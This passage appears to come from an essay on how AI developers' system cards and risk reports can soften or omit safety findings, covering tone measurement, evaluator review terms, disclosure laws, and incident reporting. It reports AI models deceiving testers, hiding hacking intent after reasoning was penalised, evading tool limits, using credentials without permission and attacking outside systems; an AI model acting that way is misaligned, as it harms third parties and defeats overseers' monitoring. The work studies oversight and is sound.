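For example, Baxter, a medical products company, mentioned possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump in its 2008 report. In its next report, published in February 2010, it wrote of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned the pump nearly three times as often. The share price hardly moved. In late April and early May, the New York Times reported that regulators were tightening their rules for such pumps and that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell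 more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

Across the whole sample, too, prices did not react significantly when the reports came out. Investors seem to have missed the changes because they did not compare the documents. Cohen and colleagues obtained records of who had downloaded which reports from the regulator's website. When many investors had downloaded both the new report and the previous one, the changes predicted later returns less well, as would be expected if these investors had already acted on the changes.

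The method would work less well on whole system cards. Much of their text changes for reasons unrelated to danger, because developers add tests, drop others and rearrange chapters with every model. The method is better suited to passages that serve the same purpose in each card, such as the reasons for a verdict on a particular risk.

### Abnormal tone in a system card

Suppose a researcher collects many developers' system cards and fits an equation that predicts each card's tone from its safety score, meaning the percentage of safety tests the model passed, and the number of incidents the card describes:

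predicted tone = −1.70 + 0.02 × score − 0.03 × incidents

A new model scores 95, and its card describes five incidents. The predicted tone is −1.70 + 1.90 − 0.15 = 0.05. Of the card's 400 sentences, 120 are favourable, 60 are unfavourable and the rest are neutral, so its actual tone is (120 − 60) / 400 = 0.15. The abnormal tone is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, equivalent to 40 extra favourable sentences.

The number 0.10 is consistent with two explanations. The developer may have good news that the score leaves out, such as a fix for the cause of most of the incidents that has done well in early tests. Or the company may be about to raise money and have told its writers to emphasise the model's strengths.

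Later retests could help decide between them. Suppose other models with the same score and number of incidents fail 8% of the tasks in an independent retest. If models with unusually cheerful cards fail only 4%, the tone was a sign of better performance than the score and incidents suggested. If they fail 12%, the tone was misleading, and if they also fail 8%, it was noise. The researcher would need the average over many such models, because a single one could do well or badly for other reasons.

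The press release study could largely rely on reported earnings because companies must follow accounting rules, but a developer chooses which incidents to put in its card. Suppose it leaves out three of the five, along with the four unfavourable sentences about each. The card now has 388 sentences, 48 of them unfavourable, and its tone rises to 0.186. The predicted tone also rises, to 0.14, because the card reports only two incidents. The abnormal tone therefore falls from 0.10 to about 0.05, and the card looks less like spin even though it hides more. Researchers should also count incidents from outside sources, such as evaluators' reports and later disclosures.

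### Why a few cards are not enough

Even with a perfect equation, we could learn little from a single card's tone. Suppose that tone varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.08 because people write differently. About one card in five would then be at least 0.10 above or below its prediction. Huang and colleagues could find a pattern in equally noisy data because they averaged over thousands of releases.

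The researcher must also estimate the equation, and most developers have published only a few comparable cards. With three cards and three coefficients, the equation would fit perfectly and every card would have an abnormal tone of exactly zero, however misleading it was. With n cards and k coefficients, the range that should contain the tone of 95% of new, ordinary cards is roughly

predicted tone ± t × 0.08 × √(1 + k/n),

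where t is larger when there are few cards to spare. For six cards, t is 3.18 and the range is ±0.31. For 200 cards, t is 1.97 and the range is ±0.16. With only six earlier cards from the developer, the new card would need about 125 extra favourable sentences out of 400 before its tone stood out.

Adding other developers' cards increases the sample but brings in very different house styles. A developer that always writes cheerfully would then appear to be spinning every result. Giving each developer its own baseline, as Druz and colleagues did for chief executives, solves this but adds a coefficient for every developer. For now, a researcher would do better to treat a surprising tone as a reason to examine the card more closely, rather than as a finding about the developer.

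### Writing for machine readers

Writers who know how readers measure tone can adjust their wording to suit. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues examined whether companies whose reports had more automated downloads changed their wording.

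After Loughran and McDonald published their word lists in 2011, Cao and colleagues found that companies with many machine readers started avoiding the negative words on the new list, but not the words that only the older Harvard list counted as negative. This suggests that the companies were writing for software, because a general improvement in business or a fashion for cheerful prose should have reduced both kinds of word.

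The adaptation was stronger among companies that needed outside finance, and so had more to gain from it, and among those with little reason to fear lawsuits. Cao and colleagues found further evidence that it extended beyond word lists after 2018, when BERT, a language model that takes context into account, became available. Companies can learn to satisfy more sophisticated measures of tone too.

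A measure can stay useful for a while after companies begin adapting to it. Druz and colleagues used the same published word lists on calls up to 2016, five years after the lists came out, and growing negativity still predicted lower earnings. They combined all the years, though, so the overall result could hide a decline in predictive power. Speech may also be harder to adjust than a document that several people revise before publication.

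AI developers could adapt to machine readers more easily than most companies. They can give a draft card to the same language models that their readers use, ask for a summary and a risk rating, and revise the draft until both are favourable. Mamirov and colleagues have already used language models to grade AI documentation, but there seems to be no evidence yet that developers write for such readers. A similar effect has appeared in a model, however. After Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning, it used far fewer terms related to hacking, while signs of actual hacking became more common.

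### Does measuring content help?

Tone made up only a small part of the information in analysts' text, so a measure of content might be more informative and harder to manipulate. If a system card said "The model deceived the tester in 3 of 200 runs," for example, the developer could make that result look better in several ways.

- It could write that in 3 of 200 runs "the model's account differed from its records". A word list that counts "deceived" as negative would miss this, but a reader looking for specific failures would still find the behaviour and its rate.
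- It could write that the model's account "occasionally" differed from its records. A measure of content would register the missing rate.
- It could leave the sentence out. The card would then look the same as one from a developer that had found no deception.

Measuring content therefore still works when developers change their vocabulary, and it can reveal vagueness, but it can't detect omissions. It may even encourage them if readers count every described failure against the model. If readers reward frankness instead, developers have a reason to fill their cards with trivial failures.

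These two responses damage the measure in different ways. In the earlier invented example, 100 reports had the same refusal rate, and twenty of them described a way around the safeguards. The table shows how the risk of a later incident changes if developers learn that readers are looking for such descriptions.

| Developers' response | Risk when the report describes a failure | Risk when it does not |
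|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Half of the twenty leave the description out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 90 (9%) |
| Half of the eighty add a trivial failure | 10 of 60 (17%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |

When developers leave some failures out of their reports, a report that describes none is less reassuring. A described failure is less alarming if developers also report trivial ones. The table assumes that developers omit or add descriptions at random. If developers with the worst problems were the most likely to omit them, omissions would also make a described failure less alarming.

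A reader can deal with trivial failures by asking how much harm each one could do and whether the developer has fixed it. Language models can help if they have clear instructions, though developers could then learn what satisfies those instructions. Omissions are harder to deal with because the evidence has to come from outside the card. An independent retest can find a failure that the developer left out or contradict a specific false claim. A developer therefore risks little by changing a word, but could lose credibility if it makes a false claim about a failure rate and somebody repeats the test. Retesting protects against false claims only where outsiders can test them, which was possible for about half of the safety claims that Moshood and colleagues examined.

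## Who can change the wording of an AI evaluation report

Researchers have too few comparable system cards to tell from tone alone whether a company has softened one. But readers can often find out who had the chance to change the wording before publication. There is a lot of evidence that AI developers have had this chance with evaluation reports, but very little that they used it to make a particular report more reassuring.

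One reason for the difference is that contracts between developers and outside evaluators are usually private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their non-public information, and that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Several of the paper's many contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have seen such contracts firsthand, but they also have an interest in a larger role for outside auditors.

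### Inside the company

A developer writes the first draft of its own system card or risk report, and outsiders rarely see it. The best view of these drafts comes from METR, which has read several of Anthropic's risk reports before publication. In 2025, METR asked whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on its models' written reasoning, since such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake favoured Anthropic, but it looks more like a failure to check than an attempt to mislead.

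Smaller choices of wording can also favour a conclusion. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using an AI model to check the company's training environments for incentives to seek power. It says the check failed to run on "a small minority" of them, which Anthropic privately told METR was 4%. The staff survey about replacing an entry-level researcher asked what Opus 4.6 could do with "modest" improvements to its scaffolding, but Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out the word "modest". The omission makes the negative answers seem to cover larger improvements too, which METR thought slightly overstated the result.

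Neither choice affected the verdict. A careful reader could have noticed that "a small minority" came without a number, but only someone with the survey questions could have noticed that the word "modest" was missing.

The clearest documented case of a developer asking for softer wording involves a research paper, not an evaluation report. In *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, Reuters (2020) reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. In an earlier draft, they had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results, but in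 the published version they wrote instead that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness.

Reuters could show the change because it had seen a draft and internal correspondence. Someone with only the finished paper could not have known that its optimistic passage replaced one that expressed worry. No system card seems to have a public draft that would allow a similar comparison.

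AI models may now do some of the drafting, but developers do not seem to have documented models drafting the safety conclusions in their reports. The closest example is a two-page section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", which shows that the company used a model to review the assessment, but not that a model wrote it. Readers could look for a statement of which passages a model wrote or edited. Guessing from the style would be unreliable because people rewrite what models produce.

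### What evaluators agree to

An outside evaluator often has to sign a confidentiality agreement to see a developer's private information, and the agreement may let the developer review what the evaluator publishes. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post and gave the details in a footnote. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidential information and intellectual property, not for conclusions about safety. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to the review.

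According to the same footnote, OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, although METR could freely publish anything based only on information that was now public. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

This legal right covered some of the most worrying parts of the post, including the internal incidents that OpenAI had shared, but OpenAI approved them. That is some evidence that it did not use its review to remove embarrassing facts, but readers cannot know whether there were worse ones that it never shared.

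METR has sometimes explained what a review removed. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, Sato, a METR employee, listed some of the material missing from the public version, including details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Such a list is more useful than a general assurance, because readers can judge whether they would have wanted the missing material.

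Anthropic had a broader right over METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, because it could veto publication altogether. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), this control was mainly there to protect sensitive information, and METR made only one change, rephrasing a minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since Opus 4.5.

A developer's veto over reviews can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, seven that agree with the developer and three that don't. If the developer vetoes the three, the public sees only the seven favourable reviews, and each can truthfully include a note that the developer changed nothing. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR announce that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared.

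The terms have varied a lot even within 2026. METR (2026) drafted a summary for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, based largely on what Anthropic had told it, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also provided extensive private data.

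| METR's text | What the developer could do | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| March: Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Redact or veto the review | One minor point rephrased |
| May: automated research section of Anthropic's February report | Redact or veto the review | No redactions |
| June: GPT-5.6 Sol | Withhold approval of the post | Conclusions and tone unchanged |
| September: Mythos 5.1 | Review and edit the summary | METR approved the final wording |
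| October: misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Redact or veto the review | No redactions, minor changes, same conclusions |
| November: automated research section of Anthropic's August report | Redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

In the November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The narrower terms may have made it easier to publish this disagreement, but they can't fully explain it, because in May, when Anthropic still had a veto, METR published its judgement that the evidence in the February report was inadequate.

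All these accounts of what changed come from METR. They deserve a fair amount of trust, because METR has a reputation for independence to protect and the developers could contradict a false account of their own edits, but the drafts themselves would be better evidence.

### What readers can learn from redactions

When a redaction is marked, readers can at least see that something is missing. Anthropic's stated rule for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report is to remove text only if it would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Anthropic also asks reviewers who have seen the full text to comment on the redactions.

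METR read all five redacted passages and thought that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property, but METR found that one of those passages contained none and was only commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little harm to itself.

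Reviewers can sometimes get information back into a report. In 2025, Anthropic redacted its evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize the evidence, because it mattered to METR's judgement. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer model, but did not disclose the estimate itself.

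Information that never appeared in the draft is harder to notice, because nothing in the text shows that it is missing. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task when told to do so. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the company's other experiments.

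The correction would have made the model look safer, so Anthropic had no obvious reason to hide it. But it changed how much an informed reader should trust the rest of the report, and the public learned of it only because METR included it in the review. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other things it said in private.

### Staying on good terms

An evaluator may also soften its own text because it wants a developer to work with it again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR set out the terms in a footnote:

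- Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could publish, but none had the right to approve the report itself.
- A company could leave without any public notice at any point before it approved that information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
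- METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a notice, not a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR said this arrangement gave it more editorial independence than its earlier engagements, which seems right. But because a company could leave silently, readers can't tell from the list of participants whether another one started and withdrew. The redactions also removed what METR called "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. Removing them may not have changed the conclusions, but small details in a report on unusual behaviour can alert a reader to a new kind of failure.

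METR also explained how its need for good relationships had affected its own choices. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. One commenter on the post took this to mean that METR had held back claims to preserve its relationships. METR's stated reason is narrower, and many careful editors would cut a claim like that. But METR does not say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. If it did not, the report would be more favourable overall than METR's evidence, even if every sentence in it were true.

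This footnote is unusually good evidence of a pressure that normally goes unrecorded, and we have it only because METR volunteered it. Other evaluators may face the same pressure without disclosing it. Readers can check whether a report omits comparisons between companies that the data would allow, and whether the author explains why.

METR depends less on developers than many evaluators could afford to. It relies mainly on donations, takes no payment from AI companies and says it cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of employees at the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models and needs their cooperation for much of its work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, of which 12 were partnerships with a developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers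 DeepSeek and Qwen. Comparing the two groups could show whether METR writes differently when a developer is involved, but the effect of that involvement would be hard to separate from differences between the models.

METR has also tried to correct the impression that it acts as an auditor, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such work and say that the best current practice reaches only the first. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible.

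Newer agreements may give evaluators a stronger position. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give them the same access as employees.

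### Two reviews of the same report

A developer that lets an evaluator read its report early can fix problems before the public sees them. This improves the report but can also erase the record of what was wrong. METR has addressed this by publishing two reviews, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version.

Anthropic shared a version of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report with METR on 11 February 2026, answered more than two dozen questions and received METR's draft review on 25 February. It sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review, as well as one other issue that Anthropic had already settled in private. METR's March review still listed six significant issues.

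One of the two significant issues METR removed was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, although such goals could also arise earlier. The other was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough what abilities a model would need for sabotage. Ideally, a test could prove such a statement wrong. Both issues concerned the reasoning behind the verdict. The verdict was "very low but not negligible" throughout, and METR agreed with it both times, so the headline gave no sign of the revision.

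The two reviews of the February risk report differ more sharply. METR first rated Anthropic's miscount of the survey as a significant issue with how the company presented its evidence, but wrote in the updated review that it had no issues with the presentation. METR finished both versions by 27 April, before Anthropic corrected the wording. A reader who found only the updated review would think METR had never objected, unless they read a footnote or the appendix.

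METR advised readers to prefer the original review over the updated one in March, when it introduced the two sabotage reviews (METR, 2026), and again in May, when it introduced the reviews of the February risk report (METR, 2026). The original is the right choice for anyone who wants to know how reliable a developer's reports are before outsiders check them. The updated review is the better guide to the report that the public can read, provided the developer makes the changes.

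Before 2026, readers had less information about what changed between versions. A footnote in the 2025 review gives totals of 17 minor and six significant issues for an earlier version, compared with nine minor and three significant issues in the published one. But METR had also added new issues between the two versions, so the totals do not show how many Anthropic fixed.

A list of criticisms can get shorter even if the report's argument is no stronger. One of the minor issues removed was that Anthropic had asserted, without explaining why, that data poisoning "would struggle to compete" with ordinary training. Anthropic could have resolved this by adding the argument or by deleting the sentence, but only adding the argument would give readers more reason to believe the conclusion. METR quotes the sentences it objected to, so readers can check the final report to see which Anthropic did.

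An outside review can also change a report before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic said in September that it discovered the fourth of its hacking incidents only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on transparency about the most powerful AI models, has also applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements are for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new model of this kind, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

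The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The rule probably would not cover a misleading sentence about how often a model flatters its users.

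The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must send regulators a report on each of their most powerful models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never see much of the most informative text.

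Under the AI Act, regulators can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit would be €600 million, far more than California's maximum fine. The grounds for a fine include misleading answers to regulators' formal requests for information, but that rule affects the wording of a public system card only indirectly.

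Laws like these could make reports more candid. A developer that knows of a serious problem takes a legal risk if it describes the model as safe, and the requirement to publish results makes it harder to leave the problem out. The laws could also produce more boilerplate, because a vague warning is hard to prove false. A developer that could get into legal trouble for writing "the model never deceives its users" might instead write "the model may sometimes behave in unintended ways", which is uninformative because it is true of every model.

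Finance researchers have found evidence for both predictions. Since 2005, American companies have had to discuss risk factors in a section of their annual reports. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors appeared to use the information. But *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, and that three topics, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all the extra length.

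Both findings can be true, since a long and repetitive section can still contain a few informative sentences. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest looking for those sentences in the text that changed since the previous year's report.

AI reports may develop in the same way, although the copied risk sections on Hugging Face show that boilerplate also spreads without a law. By contrast, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains several specific and embarrassing admissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses cases in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. This fits the prediction of more candour, but Anthropic's own rules already required it to publish risk reports, so the law may have had little to do with it.

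One way to separate these influences is to compare how reports from developers above and below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold changed after January 2026. If the law encourages boilerplate, repetition should have increased more in the larger developers' reports. The comparison would be rough, because each group has few developers and the smaller ones may copy the larger ones' style.

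## How to write and require reports that keep the information

Even when a law requires a developer to publish a report, regulators and authors still have to decide what goes into it. They do best to decide before testing starts, when nobody knows which results will be embarrassing.

### Fixed reporting items

The simplest rule is to require every report to include a fixed list of items. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed such a list in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the design and grading of the test, the model's setup, its performance, the performance of people or other models, and the interpretation of the results.

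Many of the criteria cover plain facts, such as the number of questions and the exact model version, but those on interpretation are closer to narrative. Developers should state what results would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they decided this in advance. They should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements. If Anthropic had applied the rule about what would prove a conclusion wrong to its staff survey on Opus 4.6, it would have had to decide beforehand how many "yes" answers would change the verdict.

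Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and printing a statement from that body.

STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully. This limit is reasonable because outsiders need a full description to recognise a poor test.

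In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it. They counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives. Sixteen of the 23 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what would disprove the conclusions.

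Documentation for individual tests scored lower than this combined total. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19 for its best.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which looks like no progress. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio recommends the harder format but had not yet published it when OpenAI wrote its report. OpenAI could still have warned that the easier format might hide differences between strong models.

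Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

These grades are now more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to current reports. A somewhat later table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, lists what eight companies disclosed but doesn't grade it against STREAM. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are long. The entry for Meta's Llama 4 lists chemical and biological tests but no details of the method, because Meta disclosed none. The table also lists human and expert baselines for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Reed and colleagues found missing. The two groups may have read different versions of the report, or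 meant different things by a baseline. Either way, a rule requiring "baselines" is too vague, and a rule requiring the experts' scores on the same version of the test is much easier to check.

### Evaluation Cards and Audit Cards

Authors have to fill in a checklist by hand, and Reuel and colleagues argue that this extra work kept earlier forms from catching on widely. Their Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, use software to combine public information about a benchmark, a test run and a model into one record. A card is still useful if some fields are empty.

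Each score on a card has a path of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The card also notes missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported the result and whether results from different sources are comparable.

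Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they grouped this way lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Software can therefore reveal gaps across thousands of models with little work from authors, but it can't fill them. The cards also leave out decisions made before or during a test that no published source mentions, such as a promise to use a particular method.

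Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, describe the conditions under which evaluators worked. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the cards record limits on resources, such as computing power and access to data, and whether anyone independently reviewed the work. An Audit Card would be the natural place to record that Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. Readers need such information to decide how much to trust a clean result.

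### Incident tables

Unplanned events need their own table because none of these formats is designed for them. Each row should give the event's severity, how often it happened, how many runs the developer searched, and the model version.

Reports can easily leave out how many runs were searched. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. The search method matters too, since Anthropic's first search for attacks on real systems missed one. In its wider search, Anthropic scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged.

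An entry with invented figures might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Used another team's password without permission |
| Model version | Pre-release version of 3 March, safeguards off |
| Severity | Attempted: read private files. Actual: logged in, read nothing |
| Count | 6 runs |
| Runs searched | 8,000, chosen at random from 40,000 |
| Quality of search | Found 40 of 50 cases planted as a check |
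| Response | Passwords removed; no cases found in 3,000 new runs |

A reader who saw only "6 incidents in 40,000 runs" would calculate a rate of 0.015%. But the developer searched a fifth of the runs, and its search finds about 80% of cases, so a better estimate of the total is

6 × (40,000 / 8,000) / 0.8 ≈ 38 incidents,

or about 0.09% of runs. With only six cases found, the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 82, even if we treat the 80% as exact.

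The entry also lets a reader check the claim that the problem is fixed. If removing the passwords had made no difference, the developer should have expected 3,000 × 6 / 8,000 = 2.25 cases in the new runs. The chance of finding none would still be about 11%, so a retest with no cases is encouraging but not conclusive.

Authors should report attempted harm separately from actual harm because the difference can be luck. When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious software package, the repository removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that were scanning new packages. The same conduct by the model could have done much more damage.

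Authors should also define what they count. Anthropic counted four incidents across seven runs because it treated the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target as one incident.

The main drawback of incident tables is that a developer that searches harder will report more incidents. A careful reader can correct for this if the developer states how many runs it searched and how well, but a journalist or competitor may still quote only the count. A table also leaves out the order of events, so each severe incident needs a written account as well.

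### Deciding in advance what to report

A developer that chooses which incidents to publish after seeing them can leave out the worst. Criteria written in advance make this harder. If the developer follows them and publishes no incidents, readers can also infer that it found none that met the criteria.

Suppose a serious incident happens in half of all quarters. A developer with no criteria reports half of these incidents. When it reports nothing, the probability that there was one anyway is

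(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 33%.

If binding criteria raised the share it reported to 90%, the probability after a silent quarter would fall to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour outside system cards, "with clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". A month later it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which it called part of an effort to publish such reports more often. The report covers four kinds of conduct. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits.

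Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier attacks and said that those found so far had minimal real-world impact. Publishing them is good evidence that it has begun to keep the promise, since a company that reported only what it had to might well have left them out. But a single report on cases already found can't show that the company publishes regularly or that it set its criteria in advance. To check the latter, readers need a dated rule they can compare with later reports.

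Such a rule could require a developer to publish, within 30 days, any case in which a model enters an outsider's system without permission, whatever the damage. The deadline needs an exception for flaws the outsider has not yet fixed, but the developer could still announce that a case exists. Criteria that are too broad would bury readers in trivial cases, while criteria that are too narrow would give the developer an excuse to stay silent about a new kind of failure. The rule should therefore set a minimum and let developers report more.

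### Releasing transcripts

Readers can check a developer's account of an incident if they have the full record. In September, Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack so that others could build on its analysis. Anthropic was right to choose this incident, whose misalignment worried the company most, because a developer could appear open by releasing only a mild example.

Readers can check whether the quotations in Anthropic's assessment are representative. At action 81, for example, the model wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but at the next action it concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Anthropic classified the model's reasoning as treating new evidence as part of a simulation for 72% of actions and as ignoring the question for 27%. An outside researcher could apply different definitions to the same text and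 see whether these figures change much. These checks are worth having because Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the incidents.

The transcript can't show how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. Readers need access to the model to repeat Anthropic's experiments with edited versions of the record, and access to its internal workings to repeat other experiments.

Releasing the transcript of a real attack can expose passwords, private data and victims' names, and a successful method may help the next attacker. For the October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and many details, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems and partly because the organisations had asked it to. Transcripts can also take a long time to read. The Mythos 5 transcript has about 1,880 actions, so reading it at one minute per action would take about 31 hours.

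A reasonable compromise is to publish a redacted transcript of the most serious incident, with an index of the main decisions, and to give an outside evaluator the rest. The evaluator can then report whether the published transcript is typical and whether the redactions changed its meaning.

### Printing an evaluator's statement unedited

Developers often summarise outside evaluators' findings in their own words and have had varying rights to redact or veto what those evaluators publish. A better rule would have evaluators write their own statements and developers print them unedited in the system card.

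The notice at the top of METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is a useful model. In it, Jurkovic and colleagues disclose their limited access, Anthropic's veto and the kinds of changes they made after Anthropic commented. Those comments helped them improve part of their methodology, so developers should be able to comment on a draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, but not undue influence over the conclusions.

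The developer could send its comments in writing, and the evaluator could decide which to accept and publish a list of the resulting changes. If the developer still disagreed, it could print a reply next to the statement. Confidential details would need an exception, and the evaluator would visibly mark each place where it had removed something.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. An evaluator with little time or access can be wrong, and printing its mistake in an official report gives it more authority. A developer that can't edit a critical statement may also choose a milder evaluator next time. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Only a regulator or an industry-wide agreement could enforce those terms.

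### A public record of changes

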